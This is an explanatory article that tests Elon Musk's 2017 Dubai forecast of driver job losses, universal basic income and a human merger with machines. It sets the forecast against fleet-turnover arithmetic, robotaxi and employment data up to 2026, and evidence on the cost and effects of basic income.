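# Elon Musk's 2017 Dubai forecast of job loss, universal basic income and merging with machines

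## What Musk predicted in Dubai and the reasoning behind it

On 13 February 2017 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, gave a public interview at the World Government Summit, a gathering of officials and executives in Dubai. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the United Arab Emirates' minister of cabinet affairs and the future and the summit's president, interviewed him, according to Dubai Protocol's *In the presence of Hamdan and Maktoum bin Mohammed, Al Gergawi interviews* (2017). Much of the talk was about Mars, tunnels and aliens, but Musk also predicted that self-driving vehicles and robots would put a great many people out of work, that governments would have to respond with some kind of universal basic income, and that people would probably merge more closely with digital intelligence.

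Musk had a commercial interest in part of this forecast. Tesla was opening for orders in the Emirates that week, and since October 2016 it had fitted its new cars with equipment that Musk claimed could support full self-driving. Musk was less confident about the far future. Newsweek quoted his warning that any prediction made now about life in 50 years "will be wrong", though his forecast about drivers covers roughly the first 20 of those years.

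The Basic Income Earth Network's *About basic income* defines a universal basic income (UBI) by five conditions: it is paid at regular intervals, in money rather than goods or vouchers, to individuals rather than households, to everyone, and without any test of income or willingness to work. In covering the talk, Newsweek explained UBI as "an income for the unemployed", and the NZ Herald called Musk's solution unemployment benefit for the masses. But a payment that stops when the recipient finds a job is not a UBI. Musk was also imprecise, speaking of "some kind of" UBI, and his quoted remarks include no amount or method of funding.

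Musk had already raised the idea three months earlier, in an interview with the business channel CNBC on 4 November 2016. He said there was "a pretty good chance" that automation would lead to a UBI "or something like that", adding, "I'm not sure what else one would do" (Basic Income News, 2016). He made a stronger claim in Dubai, saying, "I don't think we're going to have a choice", according to the organiser's own account, *Elon Musk warns global governments about the future* (World Government Summit, 2017).

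### The chain of argument

Musk was answering questions on a stage, so the argument came out in pieces. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Self-driving vehicles displace drivers. Musk guessed that in about ten years it would be "very unusual for cars to be built that are not fully autonomous", as Business Insider (2017) quoted him. As these cars replaced older ones, people who drive for a living would lose their work.
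2. Robots come to do most other jobs better too. "There will be fewer and fewer jobs that a robot cannot do better."
3. Goods become cheap, because automated production raises output enormously.
4. Income has to come from the state. People with no wages cannot buy even cheap goods, so governments end up paying everyone a UBI.
5. People still want to be useful. A UBI replaces the wage but not the feeling that someone needs your work, which Musk called "a much harder problem". A closer link between brains and machines might help people keep up.

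The first step in Musk's reasoning is stronger than the second. It concerns one kind of work and one technology, and it includes numbers, while the second step covers nearly all work without any. Success at the first would do little to establish the second, because a machine that can drive a lorry cannot necessarily nurse a patient or fix a roof. Musk also seems to have had two different futures in mind. Inverse's *Autonomy Will Force Basic Income, But Then What?* quoted him saying that "we need to figure out new roles" for displaced drivers, which makes sense only if such roles will exist for a while. His argument for a UBI assumes that robots will have taken the new roles as well.

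There is also a gap between the second step and the fourth. Employers care about cost as well as quality, so a person may keep a job that a robot does better if the robot is expensive or is needed for more valuable work. Getting from "robots do it better" to "there is no need for your labour" requires robots that are also cheap and plentiful. The third step partly fills this gap, since machines that make everything cheap would presumably make more machines cheaply. Cheaper goods would also make a UBI more affordable, because a given payment would buy more. Musk left open how governments would collect the money from whoever owned the robots.

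The last step in Musk's reasoning, merging with machines, is the least connected to the rest. He offered it as a possible answer to both people's loss of usefulness and the control problem, which is the problem of keeping an AI much more capable than people acting as people intend. The control problem would exist even if every driver kept their job. Musk proposed a faster connection between the brain and its digital tools, and argued for it mostly on the basis of bandwidth, the rate at which information passes through a channel. According to Inverse, he thought robots would eventually do most jobs better than people even with such a connection. On that account, the merger might keep people relevant in some sense, but it would not prevent the job losses, and UBI would still be necessary.

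### Musk's words and the headlines

Several of the best-known versions of the forecast are stronger than what Musk said, most clearly on the merger with machines. eTeknix's *Elon Musk* put "Humans Must Merge with Machines or Become Irrelevant" in quotation marks, as though Musk had said it, but the wording is CNBC's. In the version that Fortune took from CNBC's report, Musk said that "we will probably see a closer merger" over time and that a fast interface to the brain "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". He hedged both the forecast and the benefit, while CNBC's phrase is an ultimatum. The NZ Herald's transcription left out both "probably" and "maybe", so people who read the talk there could not have noticed the difference.

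Musk was predicting mass unemployment and a UBI, not campaigning for either. Basic Income News, reproducing a fuller quotation from the magazine Fast Company, has him saying "These are not things I wish will happen" and adding that they "probably will happen". The NZ Herald printed the opposite, "These are things that I wish would happen". The Basic Income News version is almost certainly right, because Musk then asks what people are going to do about it and worries that they will feel useless. The NZ Herald's text also has another error close by, "mass employment" where the sense requires unemployment.

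Musk spoke of "something like 12-15 percent of the workforce" being unemployed, but he did not use the word "global." The NZ Herald reported the figure as 15 percent of the global workforce, and Inverse wrote of the 12 to 15 percent of the world's workers who drive for pay. Their reading is plausible, since Musk had just been talking about the number of cars in the world.

### How long it takes to replace the world's vehicles

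The 20-year timeline is the part of Musk's forecast that rests on a calculation. He argued that self-driving cars would arrive long before they had their effect on society, because newly built vehicles replace those on the road only gradually. Electrek's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk says ‘almost all new cars will be self-driving’* and Business Insider both quoted him putting the world's fleet at about 2 billion cars and yearly production capacity at about 100 million. At that rate, replacing the fleet would take 20 years, which Musk noted is in line with a car's life of 20 to 25 years before scrapping. The NZ Herald instead reported nearly 2.5 billion cars and trucks, which would take 25 years to replace.

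That division holds only if every new vehicle is driverless from the first day. Musk expected that to take about ten years, so a fairer calculation would have the driverless share of new vehicles rise evenly from zero to 100 percent over that period. If the fleet stays at 2 billion, factories build 100 million vehicles a year, and nobody scraps a driverless one, there are 5*t*² million driverless vehicles on the road *t* years into the rise. After the ten years, the number grows by 100 million a year.

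| Years from the start | Driverless share of new vehicles | Driverless vehicles on the road | Share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 125 million | about 6% |
| 10 | 100% | 500 million | 25% |
| 20 | 100% | 1.5 billion | 75% |
| 25 | 100% | 2 billion | 100% |

So even if Musk's guess about new cars had been right, three in four vehicles would still have needed a driver after ten years, and one in four after twenty. With a fleet of 2.5 billion, the driverless share is 20 percent at year 10 and 60 percent at year 20, and full replacement takes 30 years. Scrapping matters less, because if every vehicle lasts exactly 20 years, the first driverless ones start to wear out only after year 20, and the driverless share at year 25 is about 94 percent instead of 100.

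Musk repeated the forecast that July to a meeting of US state governors and gave a compatible figure, that about 5 percent of the American fleet turns over each year. GeekWire reported that he then added that in 20 years driving a car yourself would be "like having a horse". That is too fast on his own numbers, because people would still be driving a quarter of the fleet, too much for driving to count as a hobby.

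However, the turnover of the whole fleet is probably the wrong measure of the effect on jobs. Most of those 2 billion vehicles are private cars that stand parked for most of the day, and nobody loses a wage when one of them begins to drive itself. A robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver, can work for most of the day. Suppose a private car carries people for one hour a day and a robotaxi for eight, which are invented but plausible figures. Each robotaxi would then provide as much travel as eight private cars, and 50 million robotaxis, equal to half a year's world vehicle production, could provide as much as a fifth of the world's cars.

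Paid drivers also use few vehicles compared with the number factories can build. The United States had 3.8 million workers in 2015 whose main task was driving. One vehicle for each of them equals about two weeks of world production, though heavy trucks and buses take longer to build than cars. Paid driving could therefore change well before the fleet does. The pace would depend on whether the technology works without a person on board, where regulators permit it, and whether it costs less than a driver. A 20-year fleet turnover doesn't determine any of these. Musk's argument for a slow disruption is sound for traffic as a whole but much weaker for employment, which is what he applied it to.

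### The 12 to 15 percent

The figure for unemployed drivers is easier to check, at least for the United States. Six months after the talk, US Department of Commerce economists Beede, Powers and Ingram (2017) reported in *The Employment Impact of Autonomous Vehicles* that self-driving vehicles might affect 15.5 million US workers, based on 2015 employment. That was about 11 percent of workers, close to the bottom of Musk's range.

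But the total combines two very different groups. Only 3.8 million, a little under 3 percent of workers, were what the economists call motor vehicle operators, whose primary activities include moving passengers or goods. The other 11.7 million are first responders, building workers, repairers and home care aides, who drive in order to do other work. A care aide with a self-driving car would still have to look after the client. Beede and colleagues thought this larger group might be more likely to gain from the technology, through higher productivity and better working conditions.

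The Center for Global Policy Solutions' *Stick Shift* (2017) gives a similar figure for the core group. It used census survey data for 2010 to 2014 and counted 4.1 million people in driving occupations, or 2.86 percent of all workers. More than three quarters were delivery and heavy truck drivers, almost 600,000 were bus drivers, and almost 340,000 were taxi drivers and chauffeurs. The center warned that a rapid transition would probably eliminate more than four million jobs, and it called for a form of basic income in response.

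The figure of 12 to 15 percent roughly matches the share of workers who drive at work, but it is four or five times the share who drive for a living. It is even less accurate as a forecast of unemployment, because self-driving vehicles could leave that many people unemployed only if nearly everyone who drives at work lost their job and hardly any of them retired or found another over two decades. If all 3.8 million driving jobs disappeared evenly over 20 years, 190,000 would be lost each year.

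The energy-policy group SAFE later modelled the effect, allowing for re-employment, and concluded that self-driving vehicles would add between 0.06 and 0.13 percentage points to the US unemployment rate at the peak, in the late 2040s and early 2050s. The exact size is doubtful, because SAFE's corresponding job figures, 170,000 to 380,000, look closer to 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the 160 million workers it cites. The result also depends on a slow rollout, with no job transition before the mid-2030s, and a faster one would raise unemployment more. Still, the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 50 or more to reach Musk's range.

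Musk justified the concern by saying that driving is the largest employer. Newsweek reports this as a flat statement, but in the NZ Herald's version he only thought that it "might be". Worldwide, agriculture is far larger, with more than a quarter of all workers in the International Labour Organization's estimates for those years. In the United States the ranking depends on how jobs are grouped, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 4.5 million retail salespeople in 2016, more than all the drivers of trucks, vans, buses and taxis in either of the two counts above. Driving is still a very common job, and an important one for men without a degree.

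### Which claims have a deadline

Critics immediately complained that the forecast was hard to score. Jalopnik's *Elon Musk's Big Autonomous Car Prediction Comes With A Lot Of Catches* asked whether "full autonomy" meant a car that could drive itself on all roads or only inside a safe, fenced-off area, and what accident rate would be acceptable. It also raised the issue of cost, citing an earlier study's estimate that self-driving equipment would add more than $10,000 to the price of a car in 2025, a large increase for the most basic models.

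Musk's own comparison partly settles which cars count toward the forecast. Lovin Dubai quoted him as saying that in ten years "getting in a car will be like getting in an elevator", meaning that you get in and tell it where to go. Elevator passengers don't have to supervise the machine, so a car that needs an attentive human at the wheel does not count by that standard. Neither does one that merely carries sensors and a computer in the hope of later software. Counting cars with only the hardware would make the forecast much easier to fulfil, since by Musk's account every new Tesla already met that looser standard in 2017.

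The start of the 20 years is also ambiguous. Newsweek counted them from the talk, which gives about 2037. Inverse counted them from the first fully autonomous car on the road, and Musk's wording supports this reading, since he was contrasting the moment autonomy appears with the disruption that follows. In early 2017 the difference may have seemed unimportant because, according to Electrek, Tesla planned to have its first fully self-driving software by the end of that year, though Inverse gave a longer estimate of seven or eight years. Delays in the technology push back the deadline only under Inverse's reading.

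| Claim | Deadline | What would count as a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all new cars are fully self-driving | About February 2027 | A new car that needs a human driver is a rarity, worldwide and on ordinary roads |
| Self-driving vehicles disrupt paid driving, with 12–15% of the workforce unemployed | About 2037, or 20 years after full autonomy arrives | Most paid driving happens without drivers, and the job losses raise unemployment by something near that figure |
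| Robots do all but a shrinking number of jobs better than people | None | Machines outperform people at most jobs, physical ones included |
| A UBI becomes necessary | None | Lasting joblessness from automation that existing benefits cannot handle, and governments paying everyone unconditionally in response |
| People merge more closely with digital intelligence | None; only "probably", "over time" | Healthy people commonly use a fast brain-computer interface to work with AI |

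## What has happened to jobs since 2017

Musk predicted that drivers would lose their work first, after almost all new cars became fully self-driving. He guessed that new cars would reach that point in about February 2027, two months from now, and he will miss that date by a wide margin. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed while a human watches the road. At Level 3, the human can look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no human, but only within a limited area, and a Level 5 car could drive anywhere. About half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had Level 2 systems, up from less than 1 percent ten years earlier, according to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026). Level 3 is very rare, and Mercedes-Benz, the first carmaker to sell it, dropped it from its latest model update.

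A car needs at least Level 4 automation to fit Musk's comparison with an elevator, and nearly all the cars that qualify are robotaxis. The IEA put the world's robotaxi fleet at 8,000 in 2025, more than double the year before. Carmakers sell more than 80 million cars a year, so at most about one new car in 10,000 could drive without human supervision.

### How far driverless vehicles have spread

Waymo, a sister company of Google, is well ahead in the United States. Stumpf (2026) reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that it had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and was giving more than half a million paid rides a week. Unnamed people described the plan to the news site Semafor. It includes an intermediate target of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. Waymo already seems likely to miss another ambitious target, since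 Quartz (2026) reported earlier in the year that the company expected to pass a million weekly rides by the end of 2026.

Tesla began autonomous rides only in 2025 and is far behind. Its service in the San Francisco Bay Area still has an employee in the driver's seat, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. In China, Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai run the main commercial services, and Baidu says it can build a robotaxi for under $30,000, compared with around $70,000 for Waymo's cheaper models. Driverless trucks began commercial work on public roads in the United States in 2025, but deployment is still at an early stage.

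Waymo's ridership in California seems to be growing, but unevenly. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from the state regulator's data, that Waymo completed a record 1.53 million rides there in September 2026, 50 percent more than a year before. But rides in the third quarter fell 3 percent from the second, partly because Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months. Its cars drove nearly 48 percent of their miles that quarter without a passenger. Remote staff also helped a car about four times per 100 rides, so the service still needs some human labour.

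Waymo's half a million weekly rides equal the work of about 6,250 full-time drivers, assuming a driver completes two trips an hour and works 40 hours a week. That is 0.16 percent of the 3.8 million Americans whose main task was driving in 2015. With 20,000 cars, each as busy as today's, Waymo would do the work of about 31,000 drivers, or 0.8 percent. Both numbers are probably too high as estimates of lost work, because some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home.

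Forecasts for the next decade are also modest next to Musk's. The IEA cites estimates of 700,000 to 3 million robotaxis worldwide in 2035. If each provides as much travel as eight private cars, as assumed in the fleet-turnover calculation above, 3 million would be equivalent to 24 million cars, a little over 1 percent of the world's 2 billion vehicles. But they would be concentrated in 40 to 80 cities, where drivers could lose most of their business even if the worldwide effect was small.

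### Drivers' jobs and pay

Employment in the largest driving occupations has risen since the talk. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.9 million heavy-truck drivers in 2016 and about 2.2 million in 2024, while delivery drivers rose from about 1.4 million to just over 1.5 million. This growth rules out the idea that disruption was already under way, but we can infer little from it about how working automation would affect drivers, because they have hardly faced any yet.

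Employment is harder to track among taxi drivers, who compete directly with robotaxis. The bureau counted about 300,000 taxi drivers, ride-hailing drivers and chauffeurs in 2016, but it has since regrouped the category, and its surveys of employers don't cover self-employed Uber and Lyft drivers. Ride-hailing drivers who get fewer trips also don't count as unemployed in official statistics. They wait longer between passengers and earn less per hour, so pay and hours are better measures of the effect of robotaxis.

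The best data on ride-hailing drivers come from Gridwise, whose app they use to track their earnings. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, October 2026) reported, based on Gridwise's analysis, that drivers in Los Angeles had been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived. In an earlier analysis of data from 2024 and 2025, released in January, Gridwise (2026) found that trips per hour fell by nearly 10 percent in a year in Los Angeles, compared with 2.6 percent nationwide. Hourly gross pay rose by about 2 percent nationwide but fell in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

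Robotaxis had a large enough share of the market to matter, but they may not explain the whole difference. The market-research firm YipitData estimated that they took 15 percent of ride-hailing bookings by value in both Los Angeles and San Francisco, according to Darth Sahara's *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. Gridwise, whose *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* compares spring 2024 with spring 2026 in five cities, warns that comparing markets cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other factors. Los Angeles had wildfires in January 2025 and protests that summer, either of which could have cut demand. An influx of new drivers would also leave fewer trips for each.

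The San Francisco figures are the best reason for caution. Robotaxis had the same share of bookings there, yet drivers earned 16 percent more per quarter in 2026 than two years earlier. The ride-hailing companies' median fee had fallen from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip while the median price stayed at $16.95. Their percentage fee dropped by 46 percent, compared with 3 percent in Los Angeles. One plausible explanation is that Uber and Lyft gave up revenue to keep drivers in San Francisco but not in Los Angeles. Quarterly pay can also look better than hourly pay, because it rises if people work longer or if the most casual drivers quit.

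Evidence from other places is thinner. Atlanta drivers want the city to bar robotaxis from airport pickups, but their union had only members' anecdotes and screenshots of lost income, not aggregated data, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). A union representative conceded that higher fuel, insurance and maintenance costs could be part of the cause. Gridwise's *Premium rides are boosting Uber and Lyft* shows that drivers' gross pay per working hour rose 7.3 percent nationally in the year to spring 2026, to $24.41. So if robotaxis are reducing drivers' pay, the effect is still local.

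### The whole economy

Unemployment in the United States was 4.7 percent in January 2017, just before Musk spoke, and 4.3 percent in January 2026. The pandemic drove it to nearly 15 percent in April 2020, but it fell to about 3.5 percent in 2022. The International Labour Organization estimates that world unemployment fell from a little under 6 percent in 2017 to about 5 percent in 2025.

The unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, so it could stay low even if a technology led millions to stop looking. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job avoids this problem and is little affected by students and retirees. In the United States, that share was about 78 percent in early 2017, when Musk made the forecast. It fell to about 70 percent in April 2020 and was close to 81 percent at the start of 2026. These figures show no sign of the 12 to 15 percent unemployment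 he had in mind.

National averages could still hide losses in particular jobs. To look for these, economists rate occupations by how many of their tasks AI can do or speed up, then check whether employment has changed differently in the highly rated (AI-exposed) ones. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes this work as still at an early stage. A high rating doesn't mean the job will disappear, since AI may make workers more productive and so more worth hiring.

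The most detailed of these studies, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), uses payroll records up to June 2026 from ADP, which processes pay for many American employers. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, according to GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026). The three economists found no evidence of job displacement across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers, and the gap has widened steadily since the economists first reported it in August 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

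The 19 percent is a fall relative to less-exposed jobs, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. If employment in the less-exposed jobs had grown by 10 percent, a 19 percent gap would mean a fall of about 11 percent in the exposed ones. Much of such a fall could come from companies hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone.

It is also compatible with healthy national employment totals. As a rough guess, suppose that people aged 22 to 25 make up 8 percent of workers and that a third of them are in the exposed occupations. The missing jobs would then be about 0.5 percent of all employment, even if none of the people affected had found other work.

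*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, put the gap at 16 percent and contains the most useful evidence on how much of it AI caused. It controlled for shocks to individual firms, so a company that froze all its hiring would not by itself produce the result. The gap also remained when the economists excluded technology firms, which had overhired during the pandemic and then cut back. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates the work rather than assists the worker, as one would expect if AI were responsible.

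I'd still call this suggestive — no experiment assigned AI to some occupations and withheld it from others.

Controlling for firms doesn't account for a shock that affects one kind of job inside a firm, such as moving junior programming work abroad. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022. ChatGPT didn't come out until 30 November of that year, so any earlier fall in hiring had another cause, perhaps the sharp rise in interest rates.

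### Office work before driving

The clearest signs of disruption are among young people in jobs such as customer service, while the number of truck drivers has grown. Musk expected driving jobs to be disrupted first. The most likely explanation is that chatbots are easier to deploy than self-driving vehicles. A company can give a chatbot to all its staff in a week, and an employee can correct a bad draft before it does harm. A robotaxi company has to buy each car, win approval city by city, and make fatal errors extremely rare before it can remove the driver.

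This counts against the forecast, but it isn't entirely reassuring. Musk expected the disruption to be slow because the world takes decades to replace its vehicles. If AI becomes able to do most office work, employers could adopt the software much faster than they could have replaced their trucks, and governments might not get the 20 years Musk thought they had to prepare.

### Why a better machine does not by itself mean no job

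Musk's broader claim was that there would be fewer and fewer jobs that a robot could not do better. Even if that comes true, people could still have work because of comparative advantage. A producer that is worse at making everything can still be the one that gives up the least other output to make a particular thing.

Suppose a machine can make 20 reports or 10 repairs in an hour, and a person can make 1 report or 2 repairs. The machine is faster at both. But if the person spends an hour on repairs instead of making 1 report, the 2 repairs free up 0.2 hours of the machine's time, enough for 4 more reports. As long as machine time is scarce, more gets done when the person does repairs.

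The same arithmetic limits the wage. Nobody will pay a person more for 2 repairs than a machine would charge for them, which is the price of 0.2 machine-hours:

| Price of a machine-hour | Cost of a repair by machine | Most the person can earn per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 | $20 |
| $50 | $5 | $10 |
| $10 | $1 | $2 |
| $1 | $0.10 | $0.20 |

Comparative advantage therefore guarantees the person useful work, but not enough pay to live on. The price of machine time caps wages. If machines are scarce, their owners will use them for the most valuable work and charge high prices, and people can earn a good living from the rest. If factories can make as many machines as anyone wants, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of building and running them, and the cap on wages falls with it.

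Cheap goods would soften the effect of the wage cap. An hour's wage at the cap still buys 2 repairs or 4 reports, whatever a machine-hour costs, because their prices fall at the same rate. Land doesn't get cheaper with them, so at $2 an hour, a rent of $1,000 a month takes 500 hours of work, about three times a full-time month. The abundance Musk expects would therefore help people afford what machines can make, but do little to help them afford anything else. The cap also doesn't apply where customers want a human, as they may with a nurse or a priest.

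Robotaxis already compete with human drivers. The driver accounts for more than half the cost of an ordinary taxi service, yet a robotaxi ride still costs the passenger more than other ride-hailing in the United States and China, according to the IEA. The gap has been narrowing as cars and sensors get cheaper. S&P Global, cited by Gridwise, projects that robotaxis may not overtake human ride-hailing in the United States until about 2041.

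Unemployment may not rise gradually even if the price of machines falls gradually. In the example, if a machine-hour fell from $100 to $40, the person could still be legally employed, but for at most $8 an hour instead of $20. Below $36.25, the cap would be less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, and no employer covered by that law could profitably hire them for repairs. Falling wages would therefore be an earlier sign than rising unemployment. Low unemployment in 2026 does not refute a forecast that runs to 2037 or later, though it does show that machines are not yet capable, cheap and plentiful enough to make most people's work worthless.

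## Whether a universal basic income has become necessary

Musk's claim that governments will have no choice about a UBI depends on three premises. Many people must lose paid work permanently. The economy must produce enough to support them, in a form that governments can tax. And unconditional cash for everyone must work better than alternatives such as longer unemployment benefits. A government might also adopt a UBI to reduce poverty or simplify welfare, but that would be a choice and wouldn't confirm Musk's forecast.

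The case that a universal basic income is necessary rests partly on permanent mass joblessness, which hasn't happened yet. Employment is weak among young people in AI-exposed jobs, but that is far short of mass joblessness. Andrea Nahles, head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, thinks AI could eliminate about 800,000 jobs in Germany over 15 years and that a similar number could appear, according to Mureithi's *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income Security* (2026). People who lost their jobs in a change of that size would need retraining and an income until they found new work, and ordinary unemployment benefits already provide the income.

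### What governments have done

No country pays its citizens a UBI large enough to live on. The Marshall Islands comes closest, with unconditional payments to citizens nationwide, as El Ciudadano's *Universal Basic Income Transitions from Concept to Reality* (2026) reported in November. But the payments are only about $200 a quarter, enough to supplement other income but not replace it, and the country did not introduce them in response to job losses from automation.

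Swiss voters rejected a basic income by 76.9 to 23.1 percent in 2016, and Finland began paying 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month the next year, according to *Universal Basic Income* (2019). *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Stanford Basic Income Lab count of 163 pilot programmes in the United States, 41 of them still active at the time. Some are fairly generous, such as those in the San Francisco Bay Area that paid about $1,300 a month for a year, according to Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026). Most pilots select low-income participants and end within a few years, so they are not universal and recipients cannot base long-term plans on them.

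Politicians have become more open to the idea. Jason Stockwood, the UK's investment minister, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that workers in disappearing industries would need "some sort of UBI" along with lifelong retraining, and he had earlier suggested taxing technology companies to pay for it. On 2 November, a journalist asked German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, whose party usually rejects basic income, about the idea. Merz said he had long been reserved about it and saw many drawbacks, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that Germany would have to think about such questions, as Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) reported. Mureithi generously describes this as an acknowledgement that basic income deserves serious consideration. In June, President Trump talked of AI companies "giving back something to the public", according to Fortune (2026). None of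 these remarks included an amount or a start date.

### The OpenResearch trial

The best American evidence on what people do with unconditional cash comes from a trial by OpenResearch, a nonprofit, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped finance. Elizabeth Rhodes, who leads the project and spoke at the same Dubai summit as Musk, says Altman originally wanted ways to mitigate job losses from AI (interview in Onello, *Can Unconditional Cash Transfers Help Reduce Poverty?*). The trial randomly assigned 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others to receive $50 a month (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*). Participants were aged 21 to 40, lived in Texas or Illinois, and had an average household income of about $29,900, which the larger payment raised by 40 percent.

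The recipients worked a little less. In the January 2026 revision of the paper, they were 4.1 percentage points less likely than the control group to have a job and worked one to two hours a week less. The employment figure is somewhat uncertain, because the gap is 2.3 points in survey data alone and 6.6 in state employment records alone. Excluding the payments, recipients earned about $1,800 a year less than the control group, or around 5 percent. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount, and households earned about 28 cents less for each dollar they received.

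On average, the money did not lead recipients to improve their careers as hoped. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs and no significant effect on degrees. Recipients were more interested in starting a business but not significantly more likely to start one. The largest part of the freed time went to leisure.

A trial like this can inform the design of a UBI, but it can't show whether mass job loss would make one necessary. Jobs were becoming easier to find while it ran. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that employment among recipients rose from 58 percent at the start, during the pandemic, to 72 percent at the end, while the control group went from 59 to 74 percent. Randomisation isolates the effect of the cash by cancelling out whatever happens to both groups. If automation had eliminated half of all jobs in Texas and Illinois, both groups would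 have suffered, and the difference between them would still have measured only the effect of $950 a month.

The trial's thousand recipients were also too few to affect wages, rents or prices, and nobody's taxes rose to fund the payments. Because the payments ended after three years, quitting a career was riskier than it would be with a lifetime guarantee. A permanent UBI could therefore reduce work by more than the trial did.

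### Meaning without work

The trial gives some support to Musk's worry that a lost sense of purpose would be harder to replace than a lost wage. Recipients reported higher wellbeing in the first year, but by the second the difference had shrunk and was no longer significant. Working less also did not make them significantly less happy. That's only weak evidence about life without work, though, since most of them had jobs.

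Hussam, Kelley, Lane and Zahra (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, separated the effects of work and pay much more clearly through a field experiment in refugee camps in Bangladesh. They gave some Rohingya refugees paid work, gave others the same money without work, and compared both with a control group. Work improved wellbeing substantially more than the cash did, and about two thirds of the employed were willing to keep working temporarily without pay. If this holds more widely, people who lose their jobs could be worse off even if a UBI replaced all their lost income.

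It may hold less strongly elsewhere. A camp offers few other ways to spend a day, whereas someone in a rich city can join a club, study or look after relatives. People may also feel less ashamed of being jobless if nearly everyone else is too. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks people could live with deep purpose even if AI were better than everyone at everything. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he doubts that policy can supply this purpose directly. He sees its role as slowing job loss and supporting people while society works this out.

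### What $1,000 a month would cost

The United States has roughly 270 million adults and a GDP of about $32 trillion. Paying each adult $1,000 a month would cost $3.24 trillion a year (270 million × $12,000), or about 10 percent of GDP. That is a little under half of what the federal government now spends.

This gross cost overstates the burden, because most people would also pay some of the tax that funds the UBI. Take an economy of three people and a flat extra tax of 15 percent, which raises exactly the $36,000 needed:

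| Income before | UBI | Extra tax | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $3,000 | +$9,000 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $9,000 | +$3,000 |
| $160,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 | −$12,000 |

The gross cost is $36,000, but only $12,000 moves from one person to another. If the whole country had this distribution of income, the net cost would be a little over 3 percent of GDP. Cutting benefits that the UBI replaced would reduce the new taxes further, at the expense of people who relied on those benefits. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, Widerquist, a philosopher and longtime advocate of basic income, puts the cost of a UBI just large enough to eliminate official US poverty at 2.67 percent of GDP. This must be the net cost, because $12,000 a year is less than the poverty line for a person living alone and already has a gross cost of 10 percent of GDP.

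So the second premise is close to true for a modest UBI even without AI. However, the net cost is low only while most people still earn. Suppose automation eliminates the first two incomes in the table and the third person, who owns the machines, now makes all $240,000. The same 15 percent tax still raises $36,000, but $24,000 of it now goes to other people, twice as much as before. The net cost rises in the situation that is supposed to make a UBI necessary, and one person pays all of it.

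Whether that person would agree is partly a political question. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania whom Rogelberg interviewed, worries that the winners from AI will ask why they should pay for other people's problems. This is a reason to settle the tax rules early, before anyone knows who the winners will be.

### Cash for everyone and its rivals

The third premise is the weakest, because a need for income support doesn't by itself make it necessary to pay everyone. Unemployment insurance is cheaper and directs money to people who have lost a job. But it depends on a work record and runs out. Marinescu points out that people who have been out of work for a long time or have held few jobs may get nothing, and the young are especially at risk. If AI reduces employment mainly by leading companies to hire fewer beginners, many of those affected will never have worked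 enough to qualify.

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If a worker's pay fell from $20 to $8 an hour and the policy covered half the loss, the worker would receive $14 an hour in total. Unlike a UBI, it gives people a direct reason to accept the new job. It is suited to a world where machines lower wages but there is still work for people to do, and it can't help anyone who doesn't find a job.

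Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* matches these tools to the severity of the disruption. The company proposes wage insurance, training grants and incentives to keep workers if unemployment reaches around 5 percent, and expanded unemployment insurance if it reaches 10 percent. It raises basic income, among other options, only for unprecedented unemployment, where it says it is less certain about the right answers. Amodei's case for UBI is also conditional. He thinks long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, and he suggests funding it through taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. In January 2026, US unemployment was still below the level in the mildest of these scenarios.

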